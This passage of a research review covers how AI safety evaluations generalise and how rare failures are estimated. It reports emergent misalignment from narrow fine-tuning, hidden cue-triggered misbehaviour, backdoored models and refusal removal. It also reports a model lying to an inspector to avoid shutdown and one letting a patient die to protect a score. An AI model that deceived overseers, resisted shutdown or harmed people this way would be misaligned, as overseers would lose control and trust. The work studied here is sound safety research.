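The experiment tests how well safety training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of prompts. It doesn't estimate a failure rate in ordinary use, because hardly anyone is likely to write to the pharmacy in this artificial form. A closer everyday case might be a hospital that fine-tunes a model on thousands of harmless notes in its own shorthand. The model would learn to read and write the shorthand without seeing any refusals in it. The Llama result is a good reason for the hospital to repeat its safety tests in shorthand before relying on the model.

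### Why good behaviour might not carry over

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed an explanation called "mismatched generalization". Pretraining teaches a model to handle many kinds of text, but safety training teaches it to refuse in only some of them. The model can therefore be competent at a kind of prompt that it never learned to refuse.

If this is right, examples of refusals should help most when they are in the unfamiliar form. The asymmetry researchers tested this on Llama 3 8B:

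| Change from the harmless-only run | Harmful replies to rewritten requests |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| Refusals in ordinary English added to the training | 38.3% |
| The same refusals added in the rewritten form | 8.3% |
| Model trained to write out each request in ordinary English before answering | 14.3% |

Further training on refusals in ordinary English hardly helped, but training on refusals in the new form did. Converting the request back into English, where the model already refused well, also helped. This is good evidence that the effect of the safety training depended on the form of the request. It doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the harm in the request or detected it and still didn't begin a refusal.

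Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly shapes the first few words of a reply, which then tend to determine the rest. In the asymmetry experiment, the models also answered in the rewritten form, so the usual opening words of a refusal may no longer have been likely. A tester could check this by having a model read rewritten requests but answer in ordinary English. If harmful replies became rare, the weakness would lie mainly in how replies begin, and if they stayed common, mainly in how the model reads the requests.

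Measurements inside Llama 3 8B suggest that the problem lies at least partly in how the model reads the requests. The researchers trained a simple classifier on only the model's internal activity to tell harmful from harmless requests in ordinary English. In the middle layers, it scored the harmful request higher than the harmless one in about 99% of pairs. On rewritten requests, the same classifier did so in about 80% of pairs in the middle layers and did no better than guessing in the early layers. The model's internal activity still carried information about harm, but less distinctly than for ordinary requests.

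The researchers then replaced part of the model's internal activity on each rewritten request with its activity on the ordinary version. Harmful replies fell from 52% to 2% in the model trained on harmless examples, and from 68% to 8% in the one also trained on harmful ones. This is stronger evidence of a cause than the classifier alone. But the substituted activity may have contained more than information about harm, since it came from processing the whole request in English.

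#### Stock refusals and a single point of failure

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They argue that models often learn refusal as a special case, in which many different harmful prompts all lead to a few stock replies. They gave two models 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. About half of Llama 3 8B's replies to the harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Only about 1% of replies to the harmless ones shared the most common opening.

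They then trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and, separately, with a fixed sentence unrelated to safety. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. When the safe replies were written for each prompt, the model did not learn them in the same mechanical way. A model can therefore learn to refuse without learning much about why a request is harmful.

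However, the experiments tested whether refusals survived later training, not how models responded to unfamiliar prompts. Replies that explained the harm in each request survived better than stock refusals, but they still eroded. In one test on Mistral 7B, the rate of harmful replies rose from 10.5% after safety training with these explanations to 70.1% after further training. Extending the argument to unusual prompts would require training one model on stock refusals and another on specific explanations, then comparing them on a type of prompt absent from both models' safety training.

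Refusal may also depend too heavily on one internal signal. Earlier work suggested that refusal is carried by a single "direction", a pattern of change in the numbers that make up a model's internal state. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, accept later evidence that several directions are involved, but found that removing one was still enough to disable refusal in four models. Many prompts written to get around safeguards also weaken this signal, although they look very different from one another.

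An unfamiliar form could unintentionally weaken the signal. If so, the model should fail most often on the unfamiliar prompts where the signal is weakest, and restoring the signal alone should make it refuse again. The transplant in Llama 3 8B is close to this test, but it replaced much more than one direction.

#### Conflicts between norms

The philosopher Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that safety training gives models only shallow dispositions to respond in certain ways, without a general ability to reason about conflicts between norms. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. A person who notices a conflict can consider which norm matters more in the circumstances. Millière thinks missing training examples are only part of the problem, and he adds that training models to reason before they answer has not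 solved it.

His argument explains some failures better than others. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict just as much in a harmful request written in ordinary English as in the same request rewritten, yet Llama 3 8B usually refused the ordinary version and often answered the rewritten one, so the conflict alone can't explain the difference. The conflict better explains failures in plain English where the situation itself gives a model a reason to break a rule. People also fall for con artists who appeal to kindness or urgency, so the difference between human judgement and a model's is one of degree.

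A tester could compare the two explanations by giving the model ordinary requests and moral conflicts, each in familiar and unfamiliar forms. If the model failed mainly on unfamiliar forms, gaps in safety training would be the more likely cause. If it failed mainly on moral conflicts, even in familiar English, that would support Millière's explanation. Both could be partly right. The distinction matters because adding training examples in more languages and notations would do little for a model that can't weigh one norm against another.

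### Unfamiliar situations

*Eliciting and Analyzing Emergent Misalignment in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models* (Panpatil, Dingeto and Park, 2025) tested models in invented situations described in plain English. In one, Claude 4 Opus played an AI that guarded humanity's digital records and had broken a rule. An inspector was about to ask about it. An honest answer would lead to the AI's shutdown, and a solar storm would then destroy the records, so the model decided to lie. In another scenario, a model let a patient die to protect an efficiency score.

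The researchers developed ten scenarios by hand on Claude 4 Opus. Another language model then acted them out with five models, following the original conversations but adapting to the replies. The models failed in 38 of the 50 runs (76%). GPT-4.1 failed in nine of its ten runs, and Claude 4 Sonnet failed in four. Newer models have since replaced all five.

The researchers kept these ten scenarios because they had worked on Claude 4 Opus, so the 76% is not a failure rate for unfamiliar situations in general. They avoided the usual techniques for overriding safeguards, but they still call the scenarios attacks, and the scripts deliberately put emotional pressure on the models. The result shows that a scenario that misleads one model often misleads others too. It is weak evidence about how the models rank, because with ten runs each, GPT-4.1's true failure rate on scenarios like these could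 be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from about 12% to 74%.

Some of the failures are also debatable. A run counted as a failure mainly if the model's replies followed the same pattern as Claude 4 Opus's in the original conversation. Many people would lie to save all of humanity's records, and a model might treat such a dramatic story as fiction. It would be easier to judge a model that hid a routine accounting error from its employer.

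A test would be fairer if the testers chose its situations before anyone knew how a model would react. For the warehouse agent that finds signs of falsified safety records, they could write 50 situations and a matching version of each in which the records are in order. In both versions, they would measure competence by the number of orders the agent handles correctly. The agent would fail on behaviour if it helped to hide the falsification or lied about it. Several people should agree beforehand on that rule and on whether ignoring the evidence counts as a failure, since an agent may reasonably have no authority to investigate its supervisor.

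If the agent handles orders equally well in both versions but starts lying when the records are false, its competence has carried over without its honesty. If it also makes more mistakes with the orders, it may just be confused. As with rewordings, the tester should run each situation several times.

### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Good behaviour spread too little in the asymmetry experiment, but bad behaviour can also spread too far. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave harmful replies to prompts unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment", and it can appear on quite ordinary prompts after unusual training.

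In a control described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, and most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model's behaviour elsewhere therefore depended on the purpose the training examples implied, and not only on the code in them.

Later experiments produced the effect with bad medical advice, other incorrect advice and even some data that looked harmless, but its strength varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. Their measure of change is

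(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model deceived in 50% of its replies before fine-tuning and in 75% afterwards, the rate rose by 0.25 out of a possible 0.5, so the change is 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5. A change of 0 means no difference, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time.

The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The two newest models changed least, and size made no clear difference. These results are not enough to conclude that new models are immune. Qwen3.8 may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture than of the other models. Gemma 4 changed little on average, but its change for deception alone was 0.425.

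Fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same prompts caused almost no change, so the bad answers were responsible rather than fine-tuning in general. Ministral's scores on ordinary tasks fell by 6.7 percentage points, so part of its result may reflect lost ability, which is another reason to measure competence and behaviour together. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

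They also found that the usual test can miss the effect. Many earlier papers used eight questions from Betley and colleagues and reported a single failure rate. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a failure rate of 0.00 on those questions but changed discrimination by 0.18 on the broader test. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00 but changed deception by 0.31. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat all its safety tests, including those on subjects absent from its fine-tuning data.

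#### Why the change spreads

The leading explanation is that narrow training strengthens a character the model already learned in pretraining. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects one character, the Assistant, from many. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to badly behaved characters. Strengthening one of these patterns, a "toxic persona", made a model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better.

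Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such patterns to pretraining text and found recurring stories about villains and domination. By strengthening individual patterns, they raised the rate of misaligned replies in well-behaved models to as much as 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of these patterns throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

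In these experiments, changing the internal activity changed the behaviour. This is good evidence that the patterns help cause the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Some researchers emphasise the intent that the training data implies, and others emphasise the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation have tested it on different models and data, which makes the explanations hard to compare.

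Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning spreads unevenly, but the pattern may be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They could partly predict from this activity alone how well aligned the answers to each question would be after fine-tuning. A tester might use such predictions to choose which subjects to check first.

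The character explanation fits less easily with the asymmetry experiment. If a model carries one character from subject to subject, a well-behaved Assistant should presumably stay well behaved when prompts take an unfamiliar form. The character may carry over while the model recognises harm less reliably in the new form, as the measurements inside Llama 3 8B suggest. The rise in stereotyping is harder to explain this way, because those questions contained no harmful request to recognise.

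#### Misbehaviour that standard tests no longer show

A developer who notices emergent misalignment may try to train it away, and a little fine-tuning on good examples can appear to work. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three common fixes: mixing harmless data with the bad data, training afterwards on helpful and honest conversations, and using a special instruction during the bad training so that the model associates the misbehaviour with it. With each fix, models could do well on standard tests and still misbehave broadly when a prompt contained certain cues.

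The fixes reduced the overall rate of misbehaviour, which may be enough for a low-stakes use. But they also shifted the remaining misbehaviour to unusual prompts, which testers are least likely to try. Dubiński and colleagues found that the cues that trigger it can be hard to predict or list in advance. After such a fix, a tester should include prompts that resemble the original bad training data in subject, format and standing instructions, even if the model now answers every standard question well.

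## Estimating failures too rare to show up in a test

Misbehaviour that depends on an unusual cue may not appear in a test of a million prompts. A tester can still put an upper limit on how often it happens, but needs ten times as many trials to make the limit ten times lower. To make claims about rarer failures, the tester needs either more information from each trial or an assumption about untested prompts.

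### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from the traffic that a model will meet in use, collects one reply to each and finds no failures. If the average failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance would be only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call this bound the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, and the hospital agent that needed a rate of about 1 in 100 million would have to pass 300 million. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

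In the rule of three, n is the number of independent prompts, not replies. A tester who collects 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts has a million replies, but a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of traffic still has a 37% chance of being absent from the test. The bound also depends on the grader, and doubles from 3/n to 6/n if the grader detects only half of all failures.

Software engineers faced this limit long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed the requirement that critical equipment in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

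They asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the future running time t equals the failure-free time already observed, t₀, the chance of failure is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000 hours, and a 91% chance of failing in the next 10,000. To justify an even chance of surviving a billion hours, somebody would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

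An observer with good reasons to trust the program could start from a more favourable opinion. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that 1,000 hours of testing adds very little support for a claim about a million hours, so the observer would essentially have to believe the claim before testing. Bridge builders can justify such beliefs with well-understood theory and large safety margins. Software developers seldom can, because a small change in a program's input can produce a completely different result. The rewording experiments suggest that language models have the same problem.

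Fixing a fault may introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the only way to gain confidence in a fix was to run the fixed program for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour on prompts far from the one that failed, so failure-free trials of the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

Computers have since become much faster, and a developer can now collect millions of short replies. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier article, observe that when more tests can be run, doubt shifts to whether the test environment is realistic and whether the results are judged correctly. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. The claim a tester can support depends on the system, the evidence and the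 confidence required. For example, a developer may be able to collect three million one-line answers but not run three million day-long agent tasks.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A refusal doesn't show how likely the model was to comply, so Jones and colleagues measure the probability of failure on each prompt in a small test. They look at how quickly these probabilities rise among the worst prompts, then extend that trend to estimate the probabilities for the worst prompts in a much larger deployment.

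They first convert each failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher failure probability gives a higher score, and the conversion spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the method assumes a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Now let Q(n) be the score that only 1 in n prompts exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives

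−log n = a Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The published formula has a minus sign in front of b, which appears to be a mistake. Converting the score back gives the forecast failure probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Each time n grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by a constant factor.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that the worst 1% have a failure probability of at least 1 in 10,000 and the worst 0.1% at least 1 in 1,000. Between these two points −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives the forecast:

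| Share of prompts | Failure probability at least | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 1 in 10,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| Worst 0.01% | about 1 in 180 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 |
| Worst 0.001% | about 2% (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 |

If 100,000 people each send one prompt, the tester should expect the model to fail about one time in 50 on the worst prompt, although no prompt in the test had a failure rate nearly that high.

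The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measurements. If the second measured value were 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the last row would be about 6%, and if it were 1 in 2,000, about 0.6%. Jones and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the line to the ten highest scores, but ten points are still few.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, and the line corresponds to the Gumbel type. The argument for expecting a Gumbel distribution here is an analogy with how a model's prediction error falls during training. That analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

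#### How good the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually defined a failure as replying with one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate its probability from the token probabilities without sampling replies. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

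The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error over all the forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

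Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The line-fitting method underestimated the highest failure probability 34% of the time, and the bell curve 72%. The bell curve did even worse at forecasting how common very bad prompts would be. It was typically off by a factor of several thousand, compared with about six for the line, so good knowledge of ordinary prompts was evidently a poor guide to the rare, very bad ones.

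Counting a failure only when the model produces one particular sentence is a narrow definition. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead counted any reply that contained a key piece of harmful information, sampling at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests. The forecasts' average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest failure probability would exceed one half.

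They also tried prompts that weren't meant to cause harm. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Estimates of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from how it would act.

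None of these forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest that going to billions needs only a little more extrapolation, but they also found that the method tended to overestimate more as forecasts got longer. A forecast for a billion prompts from a test of 1,000 would extend the line by six orders of magnitude, twice as far as the study checked.

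#### When the line misses the danger

The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. A new group of users, a new product or someone searching for weaknesses breaks that assumption, and the study didn't measure how much less accurate the forecasts would then be.

A sample from the right distribution can mislead too. If the pharmacy tested 100 of its customers' requests, there would be a 90% chance that none used the misspelt wording in capitals, which fails one time in five. About ten would be in shorthand, each with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. If the sample missed the misspelt wording, these would be the ten highest scores, and because they are all equal, extrapolating from them would not predict anything worse. Extrapolation works when the worst prompts are more extreme versions of prompts in the test, but it can fail completely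 when the model fails on them for a different reason.

### Making rare replies common

The forecasts require a failure probability for each prompt, and estimating a small one by direct sampling takes many replies. If a prompt produces a failure once in 10,000 replies on average, a tester who collects 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of seeing none. Importance sampling can reduce the number of replies needed by drawing them from a different model that fails more often, then correcting the estimate for the difference between the two models.

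Suppose a prompt has just one harmful reply, which the model under test gives with probability 0.0001 and an altered, less safe version gives with probability 0.5. The tester draws 1,000 replies from the altered version and finds about 500 failures. Each counts for only 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, because the altered version is 5,000 times as likely to produce it. The estimate is

500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

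which is the right answer. With many possible replies, the tester calculates a separate weight for each:

weight = (probability under the tested model) / (probability under the altered model)

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful replies, divided by the number of all replies drawn.

Angell and colleagues applied this to the five small models described earlier. They shifted each model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies, and kept the altered version close to the original by blending the two models' predictions or switching back to the original partway through a reply. Closeness matters because a very different model would mostly produce harmful replies that the tested model almost never gives. Those replies would have weights close to zero, and a few replies with large weights would determine the whole estimate.

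The opposite danger is that the estimate is too low because the altered model rarely produces one kind of failure. If the tested model fails in two equally likely ways and the altered version almost always fails in only one of them, a modest sample will probably give about half the true probability, and nothing in the results will show the error. Mixing in the original model guarantees that every failure remains possible, but some may still be too rare to appear in the sample.

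For most of the 313 harmful requests, 1,000 weighted replies gave about the same estimate as 10,000 replies sampled directly, and the researchers estimated that the method was 10 to 20 times more efficient overall. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts on a small set of innocent but leading questions, and it helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer.

These small probabilities explain why the share of requests with at least one failure rose so much when each request got 10,000 replies instead of one. It rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each try has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 tries, so even the largest rise is compatible with a model that refuses nearly every time.

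#### How much a rewording can change

Because each estimate took little compute, Angell and colleagues could repeat the process for many wordings. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to get round the tested models' safeguards. Rewording a request often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from about 1 in a million in the original wording to 19% in the worst rewording, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

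The lowest figures are the least certain because 10,000 directly sampled replies are too few to confirm a probability of 1 in a million. Picking the worst of 25 estimates also favours those that are too high by chance. However, when the researchers sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, they found harmful replies much sooner, so the large differences are real. We can therefore infer little about a request in general from a very low failure probability for one wording.

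Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues can also use these estimates in place of the probability of a single harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a prompt whose failure probability exceeded a given level, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for a new set of requests.

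Outsiders can't use this method on most commercial models, because it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The experiments covered only single replies from small models that don't reason before answering. Grading errors also limit how low the estimated failure rate can go. If the grader wrongly marks 1 in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, a perfectly safe prompt will seem to fail that often.

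### Searching for rare prompts

Sampling more replies to known prompts can't reveal failures on prompts that nobody thought to include. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied outputs that are rare because few prompts produce them. They removed the randomness from the model's replies and estimated how often a randomly generated prompt would make the model produce a particular token next.

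The researchers used tiny models, with one, two or four layers, and prompts made of random tokens of a given type, such as English words or computer code. This let them run about 4.3 billion prompts for each model and type of prompt, which gave them answers to check the estimates against. They chose target tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 times and once in a billion. Each estimation method then had a computing budget equal to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to see most of the targets even once.

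One approach was importance sampling, which meant searching for prompts that made the target token more likely, sampling heavily from them, and correcting with weights as before. The other was to extrapolate from the model's internal activity. Wu and Hilton split the internal state just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every observed value of one part with every observed value of the other. This turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Their estimate was the share of these artificial states that would produce the target token.

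Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find at least one prompt that causes the failure, and sometimes no one can find one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A search would have the same difficulty with Hubinger's model, which misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048.

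Estimates from a model's internal activity might eventually help with failures that tests miss, including those of a model that behaves well only while it believes it is being tested. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophe over a distribution broad enough to give every possible prompt some probability. Catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that a well-meaning model could never cause one by accident. Nobody has shown that this works for a model of useful size, and the estimates so far concern a single next token, which is far simpler than a harmful plan.

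Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined the rare end of this range. When a search finds no prompt that causes the failure, importance sampling returns exactly zero, which is the worst possible error for a safety test. Wu and Hilton removed the zeros by adjusting their raw estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, but a tester working on a real model would not have those probabilities.

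Parulekar and Liu tried another approach, called splitting, which breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. A 1-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. When applied to the models' internal states, splitting was less biased than Wu and Hilton's method of recombining states, which tended to overestimate the rarest events. When overestimates and underestimates were counted as equally bad, splitting did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were counted as much worse, the recombining method could do better because its errors tended to be overestimates. A user making a high-stakes decision might reasonably prefer it.

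### Probabilities that belong to an artificial distribution

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used splitting on full-sized commercial models. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies. It uses the vocabulary of a small helper model to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts, then measures how often these prompts cause extremely long or repetitive replies. Such replies waste computing power, but most are not dangerous.

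Their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting shows how splitting works. They began with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest 10% of replies had at least 878 tokens. They generated variations on the prompts that had caused those replies, keeping only variations that also reached 878 tokens. The longest 10% of the new replies had at least 1,719 tokens. Another round raised the threshold to 8,118, and 33.5% of the final set reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability is

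0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 replies. With the same number of ordinary random prompts, a tester would expect to see only one or two replies of that length, too few for a good estimate. GPT-5.4, at a very high reasoning setting, had a probability of about 1.3%.

These figures don't measure how often either model rambles in ordinary use, because hardly anyone types prompts like these. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge this and call the results controlled reference measures. Changing the helper model changes the prompts, and it moved some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Comparisons between models are more reliable if every model gets the same prompts, but they also depend on the helper model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to get stuck repeating itself with one helper model, and 7 times as likely with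 another.

An estimate can be accurate for the prompts tested without being relevant to a particular deployment. In the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling, the average results agreed. This supports the calculation for the artificial prompts but doesn't show that those prompts resemble a hospital's. Williams and colleagues' deployment simulation uses realistic prompts but can't measure very rare failures. A tester could try to combine the two approaches by applying splitting or importance sampling to a model of real users' prompts, but the estimate's accuracy would depend on how well that model matched the real prompts.

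### Failures that cluster

Rare failures are easier to estimate when they have something in common. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, looked for patterns in arithmetic problems that language models almost always solve. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or 10 errors in a million. The researchers varied the names and numbers in nine word problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each.

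On some problems, a single value accounted for most of the errors. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On a problem about sugar and water, 86% of the errors by Qwen2.5-Math-7B came when the water part of the ratio was 1, which led the model to convert cups to teaspoons needlessly. One value caused 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors on a problem about the area needed to grow fruit. A test that happened to leave out these values would have made each model look several times more reliable.

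Kim and colleagues used the clusters to reduce the number of runs needed. Their method first samples all values equally often. After each round, it more often samples values that appeared in failures, and at the end it corrects for the uneven sampling with importance weights. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs for an equally precise estimate. Most of the savings were much smaller, and there were almost none when the errors were spread widely.

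The extra precision separated models that would look the same on an ordinary test. On one problem, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but gpt-oss-20b made about 254 errors per million runs and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made about 614. When a model made no errors in a million runs, Kim and colleagues reported an upper bound of 5.3 errors per million, calculated in the same way as the rule of three but with a stricter 99% interval.

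The method can only estimate where failures cluster if the test runs include some. If the true rate is 1 in a million, a million runs may contain none. The researchers also knew in advance which names and numbers varied. For open-ended requests, a tester would first have to guess which features matter, such as language, subject or the presence of a typo. Arithmetic errors may also cluster more neatly than lies or harmful advice, though the variation between rewordings in Angell and colleagues' experiment suggests that safety failures are unevenly distributed too.

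When errors cluster, a change in traffic can shift the measured rate, as the pharmacy's misspelt wording did. Repeated checking may not help with clustered errors. In this experiment, the models answered each problem several times and took the majority answer. Voting removed most of the random slips but left the errors that the models made nearly every time, so the remaining errors were more concentrated.

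### Why copies of a model fail together

Copies of a model share the same weights and training, so a prompt that is difficult for one is equally difficult for another. A company that uses one copy to catch another's rare failures therefore can't treat their failures as independent. If each copy fails once in 1,000 times, both may fail together more often than the once in a million that independence would imply.

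The pharmacy's assistant fails on about 0.021% of requests on average. Suppose two copies answer every request, and a dangerous dose reaches the customer only if both state one. If the copies failed independently, this would happen about 4.4 times in 100 million requests. But nearly all the failures come from the misspelt wording, on which each copy fails one time in five. Both copies will fail on 1 in 25 of those requests, which make up 0.1% of traffic, so a dangerous dose will get through about 4,000 times in 100 million. The second copy still stops about 80% of the failures, but roughly 900 times as many get through as the independent calculation predicts. At temperature 0 it might stop none, since both copies would usually give the same reply.

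Even different programs don't fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini described experiments in which separate teams wrote software for the same task. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were harder for every team. Models from different companies may share weaknesses for the same reasons, particularly if they learned from much of the same text. A company that wants to use one model to check another should measure how often both fail on the same prompts.

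Agents can also influence one another. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated joined a single attack, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

If failures tend to happen together, the expected number stays the same but the worst days are much worse. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. On average, one agent will fail per day. If the agents fail independently, the chance of ten or more failures on a given day is roughly 1 in 10 million. If they all fail in response to the same event, such as a faulty update to their instructions, there may be no failures for years and then 1,000 at once.

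The same dependence makes a test with no failures weaker evidence of safety. If 1,000 agents each run for a day without failing, the rule of three seems to give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate per agent per day. That bound holds if the agents meet independent situations. If the danger comes from events that affect all of them, the company has observed one day of such events, not 1,000.

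## Deciding what a failure shows about the model

A tester can measure how often the pharmacy assistant states a dangerous dose and still not know why. The reason affects where else the assistant is likely to fail, and how badly.

### Three explanations for one bad reply

A bad reply to an odd prompt may be chance, if the model had a small probability of failing on almost any prompt like it and the tester happened to see it fail. The reply may instead come from a gap in training, so that the model handles this kind of prompt badly but behaves well elsewhere. Or the model may have an aim that differs from the one its developer intended. Here, having an aim means that the model's actions tend towards the same result in different situations, whether or not the model has feelings.

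The tester can separate these explanations by collecting more replies to the same prompt, restating the request plainly and trying unrelated prompts. The predictions below are a proposal, not an established method.

| Explanation | More replies to the same prompt | A plain restatement | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The failure seldom recurs | Failures stay about as rare | Rare slips with no common direction |
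| Gap in training | The failure recurs often | The failure mostly disappears | Few failures, except on prompts with the same odd feature |
| Unintended aim | The failure recurs when the situation favours the aim | The failure persists if the situation is the same | Failures that look different but serve the same end |

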